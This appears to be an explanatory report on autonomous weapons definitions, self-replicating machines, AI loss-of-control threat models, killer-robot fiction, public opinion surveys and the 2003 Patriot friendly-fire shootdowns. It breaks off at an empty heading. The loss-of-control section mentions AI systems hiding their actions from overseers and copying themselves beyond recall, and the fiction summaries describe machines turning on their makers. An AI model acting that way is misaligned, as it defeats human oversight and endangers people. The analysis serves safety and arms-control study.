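# Autonomous lethal robots and self-replicating machines as threat models in AI safety and arms control

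## What counts as an autonomous weapon, a self-replicating machine and a loss of control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A self-replicating machine makes a working copy of itself, and the copy can make further copies. Fiction often gives both abilities to the same robot, but different specialists study them. Arms-control specialists (diplomats, lawyers and military analysts who work on limiting weapons) study what happens when a machine selects whom to shoot. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, worry more about software that escapes its operators or makes copies that no one can recall. They call the worst outcome of this kind a loss of control.

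Both groups work with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of who or what could cause a harm, by what means, and what would have to fail for it to happen. "The robots turn on their makers" is not a threat model, because it leaves out what made the robots turn and why nobody could switch them off. Filling in those steps requires definitions, and parts of the official ones are odder than the popular terms suggest.

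### Weapons that choose their targets

The definition that most states have helped shape comes from talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 128 states. In November 2026 its members agreed to spend two more years on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technical components that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Identifying a target means recognising that an object in view belongs to a kind the weapon should attack, selecting it means choosing that object over others, and engaging it means attacking it.

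The draft's definition covers a weapon even if an operator has fixed the target's characteristics in advance, for instance by restricting the weapon to tanks. It also covers weapons that only destroy equipment, despite the word "lethal".

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), and its wording differs from the draft. Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out his understanding of the text. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that what matters is what a system can do, regardless of the purpose it was designed for. On that reading, a weapon with an automatic mode would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even when its crew approves every shot.

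He also drew a distinction that decides many borderline cases. If soldiers pick out a particular formation of tanks and send a weapon against it, the weapon may fall outside the definition. If they give the weapon a category, such as any tank it finds, and let it select which objects to attack, it falls inside. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes a borderline case in which a US Army missile was to carry six smaller munitions to a group of armoured vehicles chosen by people, where each munition would search for and select its own vehicle.

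American policy draws the line in about the same place. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person has picked. The directive excludes mines and software for cyber operations, so an AI program that breaks into computers is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, however much damage it does.

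Neither definition requires a minimum level of intelligence. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper for the same expert group, states that the American definitions do not depend on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is. A fairly simple device can therefore qualify, but a machine that waits for a person's order does not, however clever it is.

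Delegates have disagreed over whether to include "identify" alongside "select". They dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that they should drop it again. People always do part of the identifying before launch, since they choose the target category, build the profile that the sensor has to match and set how close the match must be. With three separate verbs, a state could give a person a token part in one of them and claim that its weapon is not autonomous. Sari would have "select" cover the whole process.

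### Where the person stands

Analysts sort weapons by what a person does at the time of the attack. The person may approve each attack, which is often called "human in the loop". The crew of a remotely operated drone does this when it watches the video, chooses the target and fires.

A person may instead supervise a weapon that acts by itself, watching it and able to halt an engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) separates this category from semi-autonomous weapons. Air-defence batteries such as the American Patriot have an automatic mode of this type because incoming missiles can leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. But the ability to halt an engagement is of little use to a supervisor who has only a few seconds and the machine's own display to judge by.

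Other systems operate without human involvement after launch. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area looking for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Its operators need not know where any target is. According to the Lieber Institute, the Harpy circles a designated area, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets and which emissions identify them, but the weapon selects which one to hit. Its user may not know in advance when or where the attack will take place, a point that Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes about autonomous weapons in general.

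Software that recommends targets belongs to none of these types. It may rank suspected launch sites on an officer's screen, but both definitions exclude it because it does not attack anything. It can still cause harm. An officer who approves a long list at a few seconds per entry exercises little judgement, so the group asks states in its December draft to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. A formal approval step does not by itself amount to human control, which is a person's real ability to understand, limit and stop a weapon's use of force.

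States dispute the exact wording of that idea. The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it: limits on target types, area, duration and the number of attacks; a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention; and some means of deactivating it in time. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted version still requires human control and judgement but no longer mentions predictability, reliability or explainability. Turkey stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

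A harder disagreement concerns when a person must exercise judgement. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, so they must verify what they are about to strike. By Sari's account, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people must settle the legality of every possible strike before they activate the weapon, and it proposes strict limits on use to make this realistic. Sari disagrees, because verification concerns a particular object. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object under the sensor is a launcher rather than an ice-cream van, and at activation the weapon has not yet found any object. He argues that the machine must therefore do part of the checking, since otherwise no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion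 that the Red Cross does not draw either. Sari seems right that activation comes before the weapon finds its target. But his argument also shows how much depends on the machine recognising that target correctly, since after launch there may be nobody to catch a mistake.

### Copies that make copies

A machine or program self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself that can make further copies. This rules out most of what people loosely call self-replicating. Some 3D printers can print many of the parts for another printer, but a person still buys the motors and assembles it. A workshop of machine tools can cut nearly every part of its own tools, but a machinist plans the cuts and assembles the result. Engineers use the word closure for the share of its own parts, materials and instructions that a self-replicating machine can produce. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out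 the logic of such a machine in the 1940s. Building one that copies itself from raw materials is harder, because it would have to mine and refine them, manufacture and assemble the parts, and obtain the energy for all of it.

Copying software is far easier. Any computer can duplicate a file, and computer worms have spread from machine to machine for decades. Copying a trained AI model mainly means copying its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. But the copy does nothing until it runs, which requires access to a sufficiently powerful computer and a way to keep that access once the owner notices or payment is due. Software can run on hardware that people have already built, whereas a self-copying factory must make its own, down to the computer chips. Evidence that a program can copy itself is therefore almost no evidence that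 robots can.

If each copy makes another in the same time and none disappears, the population doubles at regular intervals:

N = N0 × 2^(t/T)

Here N0 is the number of copies at the start, t is the time that has passed, and T is the doubling time, which is how long the population takes to double. With one copy at the start and a doubling time of one day, there are 1,024 copies after 10 days, 1,048,576 after 20 and 1,073,741,824 after 30. The doubling time affects growth much more than the starting number does. A population that starts with a hundred copies instead of one reaches any given size less than seven doublings sooner. If the doubling time is two days instead of one, there are only 32,768 copies after 30 days.

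No real population follows the formula for long, because every copy uses up some limited resource. Suppose a program starts as one copy, doubles daily and can run only on one type of computer, of which a million exist. It occupies less than 7 per cent of them on day 16, about half on day 19 and all of them on day 20. In practice growth slows earlier, since more and more attempts reach a computer that already has a copy. For a physical machine, the limit may be energy, a scarce element or a single component that only an outside factory makes. If defenders delete copies as fast as new ones appear, the population does not grow, however short the doubling time.

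### Losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. These scenarios need not involve a weapon or self-replication. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a computer's command line. If an agent deletes the wrong files and its owner shuts it down and restores a backup, this is not a loss of control in the report's sense, because the owner could easily regain control.

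Other definitions would count the incident as a loss of control. A US Senate bill of September 2025 covers AI systems that act contrary to human instruction or beyond their intended scope (summarised in Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists self-replication among the possible sources of the risk (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). So people who agree about the events may still disagree about whether a loss of control has already happened.

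*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. A deviation is mild and easy to end. A bounded loss of control does serious harm that people can still interrupt, and a strict one does serious harm that they cannot readily interrupt. Emergency planners also need to separate strict cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme on this distinction, because a response can win back control only in the first case.

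In the more familiar, active kind of loss of control, an AI system works against the people who oversee it, for instance by hiding what it does. In the passive kind, people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they trust the system or because rivals who delegate more move faster. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both. For example, a country's banks, courts and ministries might hand a few more decisions to AI systems every year, without any system disobeying or any robot being involved. After twenty years, the staff who could do the work by hand would have retired, and switching the systems off would stop pensions and payrolls. Regaining control would then be extremely costly, which is enough to meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think a gradual loss of control is more likely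 than a sudden one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that expert opinion varies greatly on how likely any severe case is.

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can kill the wrong people even when every part of it works as its makers intended and its owners can still ground the whole fleet. Barrett and colleagues likewise argue that an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard, because the fault lies in how people and machines interact.

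### Four questions for every case

The harm may start with an order, a fault, a misread screen or, in much of fiction, a decision by the machine. The cause largely determines whom a remedy has to reach, because an attacker who wants the harm will not install a safety catch.

A drone that hunts particular people must be able to recognise them. A program that spreads must be able to find computers and keep control of them, and a factory that copies itself must be able to make or obtain every part.

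AI researchers separate capability, whether a system can do something when it tries, from propensity, whether it tries without being told to. An experiment in which a model follows an instruction to copy itself is evidence only of capability. Similarly, finding the wreck of a weapon with an autonomous mode on a battlefield does not prove that anyone had used that mode.

Things that could stop such a machine include an operator with enough time to react, a component it cannot make, a password it does not have, and a law against building it. Each of these can fail, and anyone writing a threat model has to explain how.

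## Killer robots and self-copying machines in fiction, and their effect on opinion

Playwrights and novelists imagined armed machines and self-copying machines long before engineers could try to build either. Their plots are threat models of a sort, since somebody builds the machines, something goes wrong and the characters fail to stop it. The six works below span almost a century and differ more than the popular image of the robot revolt suggests.

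### Six plots and what they assume

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), and derives from the Czech for forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial people made of flesh, and an island factory sells them as workers and later as soldiers. A visitor who pities them persuades a factory scientist to make some of them more human. The robots then organise, declare war on humanity and kill everyone except one builder. But they cannot reproduce, and the visitor has burned the only copy of the formula for making them, so they face extinction too until two of them fall in love in the last scene. Čapek had noticed the problem of closure, since his robots have the factory and the labour but lack the instructions.

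Philip K. Dick's short story "Second Variety" (1953) takes place late in a nuclear war between Soviet and United Nations forces. The UN side has built underground factories that produce small bladed killing machines called claws, and has left the factories to run and improve their products without supervision. The early claws attack anything alive unless it wears a protective tab. Later models are still designed to kill, but are better at it. They look like a wounded soldier or a boy with a teddy bear, so that troops will let them into a bunker, and they kill people on both sides.

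Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began to appear in 1963, are about enormous armed spacecraft that an alien species built to win a war, with orders to destroy all life. The berserkers wiped out the enemy and then their makers, and they now cross the galaxy, repairing themselves and building more of their kind. Nobody is left who could call them off, so human fleets have to fight them.

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), the American military connects its defences to a computer network called Skynet. Skynet decides that all people are a threat, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with machines from automated factories. When the human resistance is about to win, Skynet sends one of these machines back in time to kill the mother of the resistance's leader.

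In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), the threat is a swarm of microscopic robots with no central computer. A company in the Nevada desert makes clouds of these robots to work together as a spy camera for the Pentagon, and its programmers have modelled the swarm's behaviour on predators. A swarm outside the factory survives on sunlight, reproduces, learns and starts to hunt. The people who fight it are programmers, and a virus that infects the bacteria used to make the robots helps them more than any weapon.

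The video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) comes closest to combining the two fears in this report's title. A company sells military robots that can build more robots and, when fuel runs short, consume plants and animals for energy. After a fault, one swarm stops obeying its owners. The company deliberately built the robots without a back door. Breaking their encryption would take decades, but the swarm will destroy all life on Earth in little more than a year, and armies fight only to delay it. Long after everyone has died, an AI system finds the shutdown codes and then restores life.

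| Work | Hostile will | Single controlling mind | Self-repair or self-copying | No way to switch the machines off | Human soldiers as the only defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Yes | No | No, the formula is lost | Yes | No, the armies are robots |
| "Second Variety" | No | No | Both | Yes for the later models | Yes, and they fail |
| Berserker stories | No, a standing order | No | Both | Yes, the makers are dead | Yes |
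| *The Terminator* | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes | Yes |
| *Prey* | No at first | No | Both | Yes | No, programmers and a virus |
| *Horizon Zero Dawn* | No, a fault | No | Both | Yes, for decades | No, soldiers only cause delay |

*The Terminator* is the most famous of these six works and also the least typical. It is the only one that needs a single controlling mind, and only it and *R.U.R.* depend from the start on machines that decide for themselves to turn against people. In the other four, the machines carry out an order or a design that nobody can revoke. Six works are too few to represent science fiction as a whole.

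All six plots depend on a missing off switch, which some writers explain better than others. *Horizon Zero Dawn* has the most believable reason. An enemy may learn to imitate any signal that lets an owner stop a weapon, so a military buyer might well prefer a robot without an off switch. The writers give less thought to how the machines copy themselves. A berserker must find ore, refine it and manufacture its own computers somewhere, but Saberhagen mostly doesn't show this. A battle robot couldn't copy itself just by eating a forest either, because wood holds plenty of energy but hardly any of the metals the robot is made of.

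### Do the stories change what people think?

Public opinion has some legal weight in the debate over autonomous weapons. The Martens Clause of 1899 provides that where no treaty applies, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Campaigners for a ban argue that widespread revulsion therefore counts against such weapons. Some critics reply that the revulsion comes from films. The writer Joshua Foust, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), attributed part of the concern to the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films and the television series *Battlestar Galactica*.

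Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has tested this claim more than anyone else. Her 2013 survey found that most Americans, and most of the military personnel who responded, opposed autonomous weapons, as she recalled in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). According to Carpenter, support for a ban campaign did not change when she used the frightening name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of describing it neutrally.

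She and her colleague Kevin Young ran a follow-up experiment, which they published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the respondents got the list before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half got it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed the answers.

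Neither the phrase "killer robots" nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Respondents who had watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the reminder increased opposition among the most avid viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections. Young and Carpenter conclude that people's fear comes from the weapons themselves rather than from campaigners' language.

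That conclusion is fair about the label, but the experiment cannot settle how much the films matter. People who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in many ways, any of which could explain their opposition. The extra effect of the reminder does come from an experimental comparison, but only within a small part of the sample. More importantly, a list of film titles tests the effect of reminding people of stories they already know. Someone who has never seen *The Terminator* has probably still absorbed its premise from jokes and newspaper pictures. If the films have made everyone a little more fearful, comparing the two halves of the sample will not reveal it, because both include people with that fear.

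Other kinds of context do change opinions. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two survey experiments with Americans. Respondents were more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Carpenter criticised the method. In his reply, *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Horowitz agreed that most people oppose the weapons in principle, but said he was measuring how far that opposition shifts once people hear why the weapons might be necessary. The two results are compatible, because Carpenter's question measures opinion before people hear such reasons. A government that wanted to use the weapons would make the arguments that Horowitz tested.

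Fiction could also influence policy through the few hundred people who work on it, whatever the wider public thinks. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. This method can show how specialists use the stories, but not how much the stories change policy. In her blog post *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she wrote that jokes about science fiction calm heated arguments and give people on opposite sides something in common, a use that has little to do with fear. She also noted that the media and independent bloggers, rather than the campaign groups, produced most of the science-fiction framing. But the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, also used it in the titles of two 2014 pieces listed in Carpenter's bibliography, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

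### What people in different countries accept

The campaign has also commissioned polls. In December 2020 the research company Ipsos found that 62 per cent of respondents in 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21 per cent supported it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021). A similar poll in 26 countries two years earlier found 61 per cent opposed (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* records that two thirds of the opponents in the 2020 poll said that machines should not be allowed to kill. Just over half worried that nobody would be accountable and 42 per cent feared technical failures, and all three objections apply even to machines without a will of their own.

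The newest multi-country survey on military AI found more permissive attitudes. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos question 9,000 internet users between late January and early March 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), ranging from finding supply routes on satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

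The autonomous defence system came last in every country. Even so, its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Americans gave it 4.31, Spaniards 4.87 and Taiwanese 5.06. (These averages leave out the many respondents who felt unable to judge, nearly a quarter of the British sample.)

The same people also agreed strongly that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control, with average scores of 6.13 out of 7 in the United Kingdom, 6.05 in the United States and 6.09 in Spain. This seems hard to reconcile with finding the autonomous system fairly appropriate. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since the statement is an abstract principle, while the question describes a defensive weapon that destroys enemy units on a battlefield. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people's ratings of an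 offensive weapon would have followed their moral principles more closely. It is therefore risky to cite any one of these percentages as public opinion on killer robots.

The survey did not ask about films, but one of its results is relevant to their effect on opinion. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what we would expect if a general dread of AI were behind objections to it. With the other measured attitudes held equal, each extra point of perceived risk, on a scale that included the threat to humanity's existence, went with 0.10 points more support for the six uses together. Belief in AI's benefits had a stronger association, at 0.45 points. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people want their own country to have a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it too, though a single survey cannot show whether that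 is the reason.

Fear of AI is common. In September 2026, the polling firm Public First surveyed more than two thousand people in each of six Western countries for *Politico*. Between 55 and 65 per cent, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to IRTAFAX's Ukrainian-language report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

### The argument over the Terminator

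News articles about autonomous weapons so often carry a picture of a Terminator that researchers now argue about the use of the image. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, thinks it wrongly leads people to fear machine consciousness. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he asks readers to imagine a program that, according to a careful analysis of its code, will destroy humanity when it runs. Learning that the program will also be conscious would not change the prediction. The danger comes from a machine's competence at pursuing an objective that harms people, which does not require consciousness.

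The Harpy, a weapon that dives on enemy radars, can kill without being conscious. A reader who expects the danger to begin when machines "wake up" will conclude that it is decades away. The campaign film *Slaughterbots* (2017), in which Russell appears, therefore shows small drones that kill on human orders.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, has wondered in print whether people would fear such machines at all if Cameron had not made his films. The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018) quotes him and argues that science fiction has influenced the public more than most researchers realise, and mostly for the worse. The image of the killer robot also makes it easy for supporters of the weapons to accuse anyone who raises a concern of scaremongering with a film plot.

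Defenders of the comparison value it as a shortcut, because few people will read a draft from a Geneva expert group but almost everyone understands what it means for a machine to hunt a person. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* draws its lesson from the Terminator's killer robots, and Wareham's two titles from 2014 reflect the same hope that a familiar story will make an obscure arms-control issue understandable.

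Both sides have a point, because *The Terminator* contains two different threats. The humanoid assassin is a poor guide to autonomous weapons, which look like small aircraft or missile batteries and do what somebody sent them to do. Skynet is a better guide to loss of control than its reputation suggests. Apart from the time travel, the story begins when a military connects its defences to a system and trusts it with decisions that nobody can then reverse. A military could make that mistake with a system that is neither hateful nor conscious. Unfortunately, newspapers usually illustrate the subject with the film's robot skeleton.

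### The robot that was supposed to eat corpses

In 2009 a story of this kind overshadowed a real project. Robotic Technology, a small company in Maryland, was developing a military ground vehicle that could operate for long periods without refuelling, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, or EATR, would gather vegetation with a robotic arm and burn it to run a steam engine, made by Cyclone Power Technologies of Florida, that generated electricity. Robotic Technology estimated that about 70 kilograms of plant matter would take the vehicle 160 kilometres.

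In July 2009 Fox News and other outlets reported that the Pentagon's new robot might feed on the dead. Its acronym, EATR, and the company's own description made such reports likely. The description compared the robot's foraging to eating and allowed for organic fuels other than plants, a category that could include human bodies.

Within days the two companies issued a joint statement saying that the engine would run on twigs, grass clippings and wood chips, and that desecrating the dead is a war crime. Cyclone's chief executive, Harry Schoell, added he understood the public's concern about robots feeding on people, but that this was not the company's mission. Robert Finkelstein, the president of Robotic Technology, told Fox News that the robot's sensors would be able to tell vegetation from other material.

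The reporters were right about the foraging and the military funding, but they took a loosely worded description of the fuel to include corpses, the most alarming possibility. Corpses would also have been a poor fuel, because they are mostly water, which a furnace must boil off before it gains any useful heat. EATR never entered service. It shared one ability with the robots in *Horizon Zero Dawn* eight years later: it could take fuel from its surroundings. This might have lengthened its patrols, but it would not have helped the vehicle build a copy of itself.

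## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto his jet.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a truck-mounted cabin where soldiers watch the radar screens. Its computer classifies whatever the radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator approves the shot. In automatic mode, a form of supervised autonomy, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s Army system built to defend against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues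 that this mode suited Safeguard but not the Patriot, which operates lower down, among friendly aircraft.

The batteries' main task in Iraq was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, they had no general air-defence role but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none of these missiles hurt anyone.

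### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) query, to which a friendly aircraft replies automatically. When they received no reply, they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

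The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many causes that the British inquiry found. The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by how they fly, and its criteria were broad enough to cover missiles from around the world, including many that Iraq did not have. The Tornado met these criteria as it came in to land. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

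The battery that fired on the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot (Scharre, 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*). But the operator had almost nothing to check the computer against. The missing IFF reply may have looked like separate confirmation, although the computer had already used it as one of its criteria. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing. But the crew had been trained to engage early and trust the system, and few soldiers would choose to wait with a missile apparently a minute away.

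### The F-16, 24 March

The next day a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 50 kilometres south of Najaf. This time the pilot made the misidentification, assuming that the radar targeting him was Iraqi, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. He fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody, according to US Central Command, as reported in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

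StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. The Defense Science Board's summary does not mention this, so the claim needs caution. If it is true, nobody was supervising the weapon while the crew sheltered. According to the analyst Benjamin Lambeth's account in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, other pilots had escaped Patriot radars by manoeuvring hard and calling the airborne controllers to get the battery to break its lock. That takes time, and a pilot who believes the radar is hostile has to assume a missile may already be on its way.

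### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby, so no battery could fire until someone switched its launchers to ready. Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot battery's screens showed a ballistic missile about to land on the battery.

Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, later reconstructed that night from Army sources. According to his account in *Blue On Blue* (2004), the track seemed to come from several batteries, and the battalion's command centre confirmed it. The crew had only seconds to respond. They could have checked the object's speed to distinguish a missile from an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone did.

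Accounts differ on the fatal order. According to Hawley, an officer at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley says that radar interference had created the track and no missile existed, so the Patriot missile's own seeker found White's jet instead. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command's investigators concluded that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 itself for a missile, and that the centre ordered two launches. Riggs says the battalion's data recorders were not working, which makes it hard to tell who is right. The difference matters because in Hawley's version nobody decided to fire. In both versions, several screens showed the same error, which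 made it more convincing.

Another battery, about 160 kilometres further south, saw the symbol for the other jet in White's formation change to a missile symbol. Its officers had more time, and Riggs reports that they held their fire to examine the flight data, despite orders to launch, and the second jet got home.

### How a tiny error rate kills people

The Defense Science Board argued that some accident of this kind was likely even if the Patriot almost never made a mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and some 60 batteries were watching the sky, so the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The Board gives no error rate, but the reasoning is easy to follow with an assumed one. If every sortie passed every battery once, the number of encounters would be:

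N = 41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000

If one encounter in a million ends in a wrongful shot, 2,460,000 encounters would produce about 2.5 wrongful shots on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of none during the war is e^(−2.46), or roughly 9 per cent. The true number of encounters is unknown, since most flights went nowhere near most batteries and some passed the same battery repeatedly. With only a tenth as many encounters, there would still be a 22 per cent chance of at least one wrongful shot.

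No peacetime test could have ruled this out. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million realistic trials without an error.

The Board also put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, even rare errors can make a missile symbol on the screen unreliable. If the computer flagged all nine Iraqi missiles and mislabelled just nine of the 41,000 friendly sorties, a missile symbol would be as likely to mean a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, some of them friendly aircraft and many of them nothing at all. If he is right, most of the missile symbols that crews saw were false, and the crews must have dismissed or waited out nearly all of them.

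The two fatal shots made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, which Army investigators called unacceptable, according to Scharre. The system could therefore be extremely reliable per aircraft encountered and still be wrong almost one time in five when it fired.

### Why supervision failed

Automation bias, or undue trust in the machine, is the usual explanation for the shootdowns. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley thinks the more basic problem is that people are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. The general in charge of air-defence training, Michael Vane, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, operators who have done little for hours must work out what is happening before they can correct it. The Army had also reduced both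 training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War, and Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Events after White's death suggest that trust in the computer mattered. Riggs reports that the next day, the crew of the battery that had shot him down saw fifteen missile symbols at once and lost contact with its command centre. The battery had authority to fire, but its officers no longer believed the screen and held fire. Automation bias explains less about the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had very little information that could have justified doubting the computer.

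Scharre and Hawley also both draw on the theory of normal accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island, a leaking seal, a valve left closed and another valve that stuck open combined within 13 seconds. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown that the first valve was closed, and the operators took more than two hours to discover that the second was stuck open.

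The F/A-18's loss fits this pattern well. Commanders had put the launchers on standby as a safeguard. If Hawley's version is correct, combining standby with automatic mode meant that an order to get ready caused the system to fire.

Perrow's theory explains why a military should expect some accidents, but it is no excuse for leaving a known fault in place. The Patriot's faults were known before 2003. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF had performed badly in many exercises and that it did not understand why no one had fixed the problem. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. He also points to organisations, such as the crews of aircraft carrier decks and nuclear submarines, that run dangerous, complicated operations with few accidents.

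Conditions in Iraq made these problems worse. The Board found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced only a few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

### How much damage before someone steps in

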